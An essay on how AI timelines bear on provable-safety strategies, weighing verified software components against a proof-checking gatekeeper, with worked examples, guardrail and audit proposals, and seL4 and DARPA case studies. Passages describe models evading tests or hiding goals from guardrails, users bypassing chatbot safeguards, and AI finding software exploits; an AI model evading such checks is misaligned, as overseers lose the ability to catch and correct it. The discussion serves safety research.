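# How AI Timelines Divide Provable-Safety Strategies: Verified Components or a Gatekeeper for General AI

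## What can be proved about AI, and how long there may be to prove it

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a precise written requirement. Engineers already use it on aircraft controllers and medical devices, where testing alone would leave too much risk. Some AI researchers want proofs of this kind for powerful AI too, but they disagree about what to build first.

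Some favour a component strategy, which means verifying bounded pieces of software, such as an operating-system kernel, a firewall or a cryptographic library, and deploying each piece when it is ready. Others favour a gatekeeper strategy, which means building a system that lets a powerful AI act, or release its products, only after a checker has accepted a proof of safety. Which strategy seems sensible depends a good deal on a person's timeline, their belief about when a given level of AI will arrive, which is best stated as a probability distribution. That level is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

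### One small proof

For example, an insulin pump might receive a requested dose *r* from another program, perhaps one that nobody fully understands. The pump has a maximum dose *L*, and a short piece of code decides what dose *d* to deliver.

The specification is the precise requirement to be proved. Here, the delivered dose must always satisfy 0 ≤ *d* ≤ *L*, and the pump must deliver any request between 0 and *L* unchanged, so that *d* = *r*.

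The program has three branches. If *r* is below 0, deliver 0. If *r* is above *L*, deliver *L*. Otherwise deliver *r*.

The proof covers each branch in turn. In the first branch, *d* is 0, which is in the permitted range, and the second clause does not apply because the request was negative. In the second branch, *d* is *L*, which is also in range, and the second clause does not apply because the request was again outside the bounds. In the third, *r* is in range and *d* equals *r*, so both clauses hold. There are no other branches, so the program meets the specification for every possible request, including those no tester would have thought to try.

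A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. It would reject the proof just given because the first two branches work only if *L* is not negative, and that assumption was never stated. It would accept the proof if *L* ≥ 0 were added as an assumption.

Because the checker is small, people can inspect it closely and then leave the proofs unread. This matters once proofs grow long. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, published a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that at first ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, as Inc. Russia reported. (The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved.)

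People still have to read the specification, and many of the problems originate there. Without its second clause, a pump that never delivers any insulin would pass with a valid proof. If *L* is set for an adult and the pump is fitted to a child, the child is in danger even though the theorem is still true.

The theorem also only relates one number to another, and doesn't show what happens to the patient's blood sugar. To prove that blood sugar never falls dangerously low, the engineer needs equations for how a body responds to insulin, food and exercise. Such equations are a world model, a mathematical description of a system's surroundings that people use to state and prove what the system's actions can cause.

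### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed to do for AI in general roughly what the engineer does for the pump. They begin by criticising testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, they note, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Tests can reveal failures, but passing them puts no firm bound on the failures that remain, especially when someone is looking for them.

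The proposed alternative, guaranteed safe AI, is a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of a given AI output, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the best case, the guarantee is a proof. Otherwise, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computing time.

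A safety proof that holds only "relative to the world model" is worth rather little if the model is mediocre and the AI acts for a long time. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that the AI stays safe for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that confidence in the real-world outcome should then be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if the error rate is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if it is one in a million.

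The co-authors grade world models from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a set of probabilistic models of cause and effect, and at level 4 someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The theorem about the pump's dose belongs near level 5, while a theorem about the patient's blood sugar would need a model at about level 3.

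Specifications are also rated on a scale, from 0 (none) to 7 (everything that people might want, in all contexts). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and engineers write them routinely. Open-ended systems are harder to specify. For example, a chatbot might be required never to give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and reasonable people disagree over what counts as harm. One can specify a measurable proxy instead, but under strong optimisation proxies tend to diverge from what they were meant to measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. So the more capable the AI, the more accurate the specification has to be.

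One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. They add that an AI dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second reply seems right, but it shows only that a good model could exist, perhaps inside the AI, whereas the guarantee needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is sound, but the wider the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

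### A verified firewall and a gatekeeper for general AI

A firewall decides which network traffic may pass. Its specification might be that no message from outside reaches a protected machine unless a listed rule permits it. The world model covers little more than the format of messages and the behaviour of the processor. A proof would cover every possible message, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

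The proof would leave out a lot. The administrator may have written a foolish rule, the processor may have a flaw that its manual omits, an employee may give away a password, and harmful traffic may pass because a legitimate rule allows it. None of this makes the proof false, and the firewall blocks one class of attack from the day its owner installs it, whether or not anyone has solved a larger problem about AI.

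A gatekeeper for general AI would have to offer an end-to-end guarantee, meaning one that covers the whole AI system's effects in the world. Under the 2024 definition, the world model must include all potential future effects that bear on the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible. For an AI that designs drugs, these include what a molecule does in the body, while for an AI that advises governments, trades and writes software, the model has to cover people, markets and other AI systems. The proof does not cover effects that the model leaves out, and a capable AI may be good at finding them.

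The gatekeeper's advantage over any firewall is that nobody has to understand the AI inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that an AI could remain entirely opaque and still qualify, so long as its outputs pass the gatekeeper's checks. This advantage is enormous if trustworthy AI turns out to be very hard to train. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a gatekeeper before it changed course in 2025 and 2026.

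Intermediate products include a gatekeeper for one power grid or one kind of medical device. They get harder to build as the setting gets more open.

### Where the timelines stand

Forecasters rarely predict the same event, so a date means little without a definition of the event. Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It published one forecast in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a much more alarming one in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Some of the longest forecasts come from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared that panel with other forecasters, including the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual *State of AI Report* ends with predictions. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general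 intelligence, which each forecaster defines in their own way or leaves undefined.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
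| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, surveyed 20 April to 11 May 2026, in Lee | AGI | Beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Benaich, 8 October 2026, in Lee | AGI | None | 2027 |

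The panel's median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The April figure for an Automated Coder is surely out of date, because people who expect AI to replace researchers in 2027 wouldn't expect it to wait until 2028 to replace programmers.

The main change between April and November was a report from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. It estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing part of the research.

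According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

Lifland and colleagues ran the estimate through several methods. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Another extrapolates from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. Their own fuller model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. Even if the evidence is accepted as it stands, these dates span about sixteen months. In August, even the most aggressive version of the fuller model gave a below 4% chance of so much acceleration by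 November, which is a reason both to revise the forecast and to trust the model less.

METR's better-known measure is the task horizon, the length of job, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a full title that includes the words "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, reports that the best models now finish tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would reach a working year in the summer of 2028.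 If each doubling took twice as long, it would do so in the spring of 2030.

### Why the dates lie decades apart

Estimates of how long there may be depend partly on how the question is worded. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026), a self-published review, reports that expert medians shift by more than seventy years when a survey asks about the full automation of all occupations instead of AI that can do all cognitive tasks. An AI that can do AI research might not be able to do a lawyer's job, let alone do it cheaply.

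But the definitions matter less to someone who expects AI to improve itself quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reasons that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon build the more general systems, so the milestones would fall close together. Someone who expects the need for experiments, chips or human judgment to slow this process can accept an early date for the first milestone and a very late one for the last.

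Forecasters also disagree about which evidence to extrapolate from. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. This is the best evidence for slower progress. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable detail, and METR found the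 acceleration in Anthropic's models, so the two camps are partly looking at different companies.

Recent track records favour forecasters who expect faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results should count against the panel's median of 2050, as should the panel's having answered half a year before METR's report, but eighteen months of progress cannot settle a question about the next twenty-five years.

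Forecasters who expect fast progress have also changed their estimates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and the end of 2029 by that August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But thezvi, who thinks most people are still too complacent, puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His estimate seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the expected case, given how much of November's revision rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect.

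A planner has to assign real probability to general AI arriving in the next two years, in the early 2030s and around the middle of the century, and consider which product is worth building if it arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2050.

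## How an arrival date turns into a choice of strategy

A team that verifies components can deliver them one at a time, and each finished kernel, firewall or library removes a little risk even if the team never finishes another. A gatekeeper for general AI is a single product that removes almost no risk unless it is finished before transformative AI arrives and the developers of powerful AI use it.

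The gatekeeper is therefore the better bet when

P(D before A) × P(adoption) × *g* > *c*

Here P(adoption) is the chance that developers use the gatekeeper if it is ready in time, *g* is the share of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that it would then remove, and *c* is the share that verified components remove by A. If the risk would otherwise be 10%, removing a fifth of it leaves 8%. The starting risk doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies both sides.

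### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a gatekeeper is equally likely to become ready at any moment between the start of 2027 and the start of 2032. It then has a 20% chance of being ready by the start of 2028 and a 60% chance by the start of 2030. Suppose also that developers are certain to adopt the gatekeeper, that it would remove 80% of the risk, and that components would remove 10%.

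If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2028, the gatekeeper removes 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 16% of the risk on average, compared with 10% for components. The gatekeeper removes more on average even though it will probably be late, because it removes so much of the risk when it is on time. If AI arrives at the start of 2030, the averages are 48% for the gatekeeper and 10% for components.

Now suppose the chance of adoption is only 25%. If AI arrives in 2028, the gatekeeper's figure falls to 4%, so components are the better choice. If it arrives in 2030, the figure is 12%, so the gatekeeper is still slightly better. Two people who agree that AI will arrive in 2028 can therefore disagree about what to build, because one expects developers to cooperate and the other doesn't.

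Rearranging the inequality shows that the two strategies tie when the chance of adoption equals *c* / (P(D before A) × *g*). That is 62.5% if transformative AI arrives at the start of 2028 and about 21% for 2030. It falls to 12.5% once the gatekeeper is certain to be ready before transformative AI arrives, and extra time can't lower it further. On these numbers, someone who puts the chance of adoption below 12.5% should prefer components even if transformative AI is fifty years away.

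The example understates how much risk components can remove, because teams will keep verifying software. If the share of risk that components remove grows by five percentage points a year, it rises from 10% at the start of 2028 to 20% in 2030 and 30% in 2032. With adoption at 25%, the gatekeeper can never remove more than 20% of the risk (a quarter of 80%), so components are the better choice at every date.

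The finish date also has to allow for installation. If developers need a year to build a gatekeeper into their systems, its chance of being in use by the start of 2028 drops from 20% to zero. But the example ignores AI that writes proofs, which could bring D forward along with A.

An unfinished gatekeeper might be worth something too. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can guide future AIs that do research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgment about what to work on. With adoption at 25% and arrival in 2028, the unfinished work would have to remove 7.5% of the risk in this way for the strategies to tie. That is three-quarters of the reduction from all the finished components, which seems a lot to expect. A proof checker would let people accept the AI's proofs without trusting the AI, but they would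 still have to judge its specifications and world models, and do so quickly.

### Strict gatekeepers are harder to sell

The example treats adoption and *g* as separate numbers, but in practice raising one tends to lower the other. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a language model can produce any finite string of text. A perfect guard blocks every output that a policy forbids and allows all others. A computer program can be a perfect guard for a policy if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output violates that policy.

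For some precise policies, no such algorithm exists. For example, a policy might forbid any program that would ever delete a user's files. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and it follows that none can decide whether an arbitrary program would ever delete those files. A guard that blocks every forbidden program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

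This loss is built into a gatekeeper that requires proofs, because it blocks even harmless programs if nobody has proved them harmless. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen with outputs that anyone wants, and some policies, such as the insulin pump's dose limit, are easy to decide. But users lose something whenever the gatekeeper blocks a good output, which puts its developer at a disadvantage against rivals that have no gatekeeper. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* adds that even a guard that stops every unsafe output can create risk through what it excludes. For example, patients could die because a guard blocked correct advice from a hospital's AI.

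The strictest gatekeeper may not be the best choice, because it may be less likely to be adopted. If a strict version would remove 80% of the risk but has a 25% chance of adoption, it removes 20% on average. A more permissive version that would remove only 40% but has a 75% chance of adoption removes 30% on average.

Cost also affects adoption. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer has to pay for thorough testing again with every new AI system, whereas good specifications and verification methods, once they exist, could make each further check much cheaper. This is a good reason to expect adoption to rise over the years, but it helps less on a short timeline, when the first developer to face the initial cost may be the only one that matters.

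### Planning for one date or for many

A common way to handle uncertainty about A is to plan for the most likely date, but this can pick the wrong strategy. Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving at the start of 2028, a 30% chance at the start of 2030 and a 30% chance at the start of 2032, while adoption stays at 25% and the components' share at 10%. A planner who looks only at 2028 ignores 60% of the probability and chooses components, because they remove 10% of the risk and the gatekeeper removes only 4%. Over all three dates, the gatekeeper removes an average of 0.4 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% + 0.3 × 20% = 11.2% of the risk, so it is slightly better.

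In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a reasonable person should spread their probability over a wide range of years, rather than have short or long timelines, because well-informed people have disagreed for a long time. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median arrival date for transformative AI (AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science) is 2038, but that he can't rule out it coming within nine months.

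Another rule is to plan for the dates at which one's work would change the outcome. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time, and advises planners to consider both the leverage and the probability of each scenario. According to the note's forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, some major considerations favor focusing on longer timelines, including the expected value of the future, which people have particularly neglected. The usual argument for short timelines leaves these considerations out. Many people assume that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon, perhaps because few others will have had time to help.

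Leverage also depends on what the person is building. Suppose a funder pulls out, which delays the gatekeeper by six months. In the example, the gatekeeper's chance of being ready falls by ten percentage points for any arrival date between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032. If AI arrives after the middle of 2032, the delay makes no difference, because the gatekeeper is ready by then even with the delay. So money for a gatekeeper does the most good if AI arrives in the years when it's uncertain whether the builders will have finished.

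This rule works only if the planner keeps using the probabilities of all three arrival dates. A gatekeeper team might reason that its work will matter only if AI arrives late, and so assume arrival in 2032, when the gatekeeper would remove 20% of the risk and components 10%. But the team's need for a late arrival is no evidence that AI will arrive late. If the probabilities of the three dates are actually 70%, 20% and 10%, the gatekeeper removes 7.2% of the risk on average, which is less than components remove.

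People sometimes avoid using probabilities by choosing the plan whose worst case they would regret least. The gatekeeper's largest shortfall against components is six percentage points, if AI arrives in 2028, while components fall ten points short of the gatekeeper if it arrives in 2032. Minimising regret therefore favours the gatekeeper, even if 2032 is very unlikely. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a common mistake, along with treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual.

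A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* gives a reason to lean towards early dates anyway. They expect that work aimed at short timelines will usually stay useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines will be less useful if AI comes soon. This seems right about verified software, since a sound firewall will still block attacks in 2035. But a gatekeeper also needs a world model, and someone who spends ten years on verified components may end up without one.

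### Weaker guarantees first

Planners can also partly avoid the choice by building a weak gatekeeper first and improving it. Nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio, ranging from simple tests to full proofs, that keeps the best available protection ready at every stage. They expect some quick partial successes, such as chips that work only in permitted places, remote off-switches and verified sensors, which would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals failed.

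In addition to their scales for world models and specifications, they have one for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10. Consider an AI that drives a car. At level 1 its makers test it informally, and at level 2 they use standard tests that allow comparison with other cars. At levels 4 and 5 an automated tool searches for situations in which the car fails, and at level 5 the tool can use the AI's internal states as well as its behaviour. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible situation if it ran forever, but it gives little assurance at any given time. At level 8 the makers can stop the search and know how much they have left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a full proof. Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read.

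Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need at least level 8, and that level 9 is enough for a full proof because a small proof checker can verify it.

A staged plan would have to climb all three scales together. Suppose the world model is at level 1, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. A level 9 proof about it gives a precise limit on the chance of failure in the simulator, but improving the verifier further would not narrow the gap between the simulator and the road.

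Builders can also vary where and for how long a guarantee applies. In one example, a car must obey a full set of traffic rules in the situations its builders have modelled, and a smaller set of core safety rules everywhere else. A monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and if it finds any, a simple backup controller takes over. The builders could also approve the AI for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval.

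Short periods make the proofs easier, but they help with a faulty world model only if somebody learns something between periods. If the world model has an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the lower bound on safety is 37% over a thousand steps and about 90% over a hundred. But ten approvals of a hundred steps each lower it to 37% again, unless the monitor has caught errors along the way.

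For comparison, suppose a weaker gatekeeper is equally likely to be ready at any time in 2027 or 2028 and removes 30% of the risk. Developers have a 50% chance of adopting it because it blocks less. The table gives the average share of risk removed, with the other invented numbers unchanged.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Components | Weaker gatekeeper | Full gatekeeper, 25% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
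| Start of 2028 | 10% | 7.5% | 4% |
| Start of 2030 | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Start of 2032 | 10% | 15% | 20% |

With the 40%, 30% and 30% chances used earlier, the weaker gatekeeper does best on average, at 12%. But each column assumes a team puts all its effort into one product. A team that builds the products in sequence gets most of the benefits only if the work on one carries over to the next.

Planners outside the provable-safety camp have also tried to prepare for any arrival date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, assumes that timelines are uncertain and aims for methods that developers could put in place at any time. It leaves some dangers for later, including superintelligence, partly because it assumes that AI's abilities won't jump suddenly as inputs grow, so developers will see new dangers coming. DeepMind acknowledges that AI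 which improves AI could advance too fast for this approach, and proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well, but does not claim to know whether that research would keep up in the long run.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, has his own staged plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals. It could help researchers directly or act as a guardrail, checking another AI's proposed actions before they take effect.

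The guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. It resembles a gatekeeper, except that it estimates risk where a full gatekeeper would require a proof.

In the paper, Bengio and colleagues plan for both short and long timelines, an approach they call "anytime preparedness". In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanations of what might go wrong, and use it as a guardrail. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every candidate explanation by how well it fits the evidence. They accept that the weaker short-term guardrail may be all that anyone can build before uncontrolled AI becomes a serious risk.

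Some work would carry over between the stages, such as methods for turning ordinary text into separate statements that can be true or false, but the safety argument would not. Training from scratch is meant to avoid a problem with existing language models, which imitate people and may pick up human-like goals. A guardrail made from such a model has the same problem. On the 2024 scale for specifications, a safety rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets is at level 2 of 7. The early guardrail is therefore a different and less trustworthy kind of product, and finishing it would be little evidence of how close the later one is.

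An early experiment shows how much a guardrail's effectiveness depends on its threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of a simple game in which an agent chose repeatedly among actions, some of which could kill it. One guardrail, which "cheated" by using the true probability of death, prevented nearly all deaths when the threshold was low enough, but many agents died when it was 10%. The risk accumulates with repeated actions, so an agent that takes ten actions, each with a 10% chance of death, survives only about a third of the time.

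When a guardrail had to estimate the danger, a cautious version that used the highest estimate among the plausible theories usually overestimated the harm and so blocked more than it needed to. When the researchers counted fewer theories as plausible, it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. A toy game can't show how large these errors would be for a real AI, but a stricter threshold will make the AI somewhat safer and somewhat less widely adopted.

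The 2025 paper also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. This affects D because a guardrail that is good enough for the AI of 2027 may not be good enough a year later, so the team has to finish a more capable guardrail before each new generation of AI arrives. The paper leaves open whether the method could guarantee safety when a general AI agent hides its goals.

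Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the long-term stage further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with its guardrail in place. To cause a catastrophe, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among the predictors that training could produce, and training does not favour them because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

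The proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The design also depends on contextualization, a step that labels each item of training data as either a direct observation or something a person claimed. Bengio and colleagues state what this step must achieve but do not yet have a complete algorithm for it. These limits give a planner reason to set *g* somewhat lower than the word "guardrail" suggests and to be cautious about an early D for the strong version.

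### Bumpers instead of proofs

Someone with very short timelines may decide that neither proofs nor a new kind of AI will be ready in time, and rely on tests instead. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the researcher Sam Bowman argues for this approach to early AGI, meaning AI that is about as capable as human experts and could do much of the work of AI research.

The developer trains such a model to be helpful and harmless in the usual way, and audits it at several points during training. In some audits the developer examines the model's internal workings, and in others it tries to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer releases it and keeps watching for signs the audits missed.

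Bowman would prefer a thorough understanding of alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. But he thinks gaining that understanding could easily take many years, and nobody can count on developers to wait because of competition, weak regulation and the large benefits of powerful AI. He also thinks present training methods can probably align early AGI, though they will sometimes fail. No single test is reliable enough, but he expects that a model at this level couldn't evade half a dozen good ones at once.

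His main evidence was that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This covered models up to Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and those models were well short of early AGI. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a case that no test could catch would probably go unnoticed.

Bowman also warns that each time developers find a problem, retrain and test again, they select a little for models that can pass the tests without being safe. They might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm if they have many excellent and varied tests, but a handful of repeats could ruin a set of two or three poor ones. He expects the approach to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety.

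Bumpers could weaken the case for a gatekeeper, because both are meant to catch a misaligned AI. Suppose the tests catch half the risk that the gatekeeper would remove, and none of the risk that verified software removes. The gatekeeper's share then falls from 80% to 40%. In the first example, with arrival in 2028 and certain adoption, the gatekeeper removes 8% of the risk, less than the 10% that verified components remove.

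But bumpers could also give the gatekeeper's builders more time. If bumpers work for early AGI and fail only for the systems that come after it, the gatekeeper isn't needed until those later systems arrive. If early AGI arrived at the start of 2028 and the later systems followed two years after, the builders would have until the start of 2030, and their chance of being ready would rise from 20% to 60%. If AI improves itself quickly, though, the gap might be a few months.

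## Why short timelines lead some advocates to verified components

Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 and doubts that a gatekeeper could be ready by then still needs a reason to think verified software would remove a worthwhile share of the risk. The usual argument is that AI is enabling many more people to attack computers, and that much of the early danger from AI will come through computers. Engineers can specify software precisely enough to prove things about it, and a verified component helps from the day someone installs it, whatever happens later.

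### More attackers, and a bounded target

There is strong evidence that attacks are getting easier. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives several examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

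Nora Ammann, who directs the programme, describes the method in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). A short script prompted the model to read each file, find an exploitable flaw and check that the exploit worked, with a little steering from an expert. Defenders can run the same script, but they then have to write a fix, test it and install it without interrupting a service that people depend on. Many operators already have a backlog of fixes to install, and each fix removes only one flaw.

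A proof can rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities at once. Many attacks work by finding an input that drives a program into a state its designers didn't intend. ARIA argues that if engineers can specify the permitted behaviours and prove that the program stays within them, no such input exists. A remote attacker can only send bits, so the proof doesn't need to model human behaviour.

Writing the specification can still be hard. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and its short specification requires the translation to do what the original does. Nobody can state so briefly what an operating system should do. A former cryptography researcher, commenting on a 2024 forum post about provable safety, recalled that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler-looking ideas of security.

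### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about practical software concerns seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel does only the few jobs that need this access, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. A second version adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the working program, 8,700 lines of C. They proved that the second version does only what the abstract specification allows, and that the C program does only what the second version allows. If their assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck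 in a loop, and attackers cannot compromise it by sending malformed requests.

Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that no two objects in memory overlap. The whole proof ran to 200,000 lines, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and nine on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Later accounts give other figures, partly because they count different things. ARIA gives 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, a line count that seems to include 600 lines of low-level assembly code that the 2009 proof did not cover.

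At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need six person-years of proof, because they could reuse the tools, but even at that rate a million lines would take about 700. So anyone pursuing a component strategy has to choose the components carefully or greatly reduce the labor that proofs require, which AI has begun to do.

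The effort found mistakes that ordinary use had missed. Before the team began verifying the C program, student projects and work to port it to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many were bad enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware were all correct. The team later removed the compiler from this list by proving that its output matched the C program. They also found that changes to the kernel could require a lot of extra proof work. A simple new feature took less than a week, but one that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year because it broke invariants throughout the kernel. Such delays are a drawback if AI makes the rest of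 the computer industry move faster.

### DARPA's drone and helicopter

A kernel is useful only as part of a larger system. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software in vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

At the start, DARPA gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves.

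The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. That is nine times the length of seL4, which was possible partly because they proved much less about most of it. They wrote many parts in a new language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the software as a whole was free of such errors, that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any genuine message that reached the aircraft would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, and couldn't break in.

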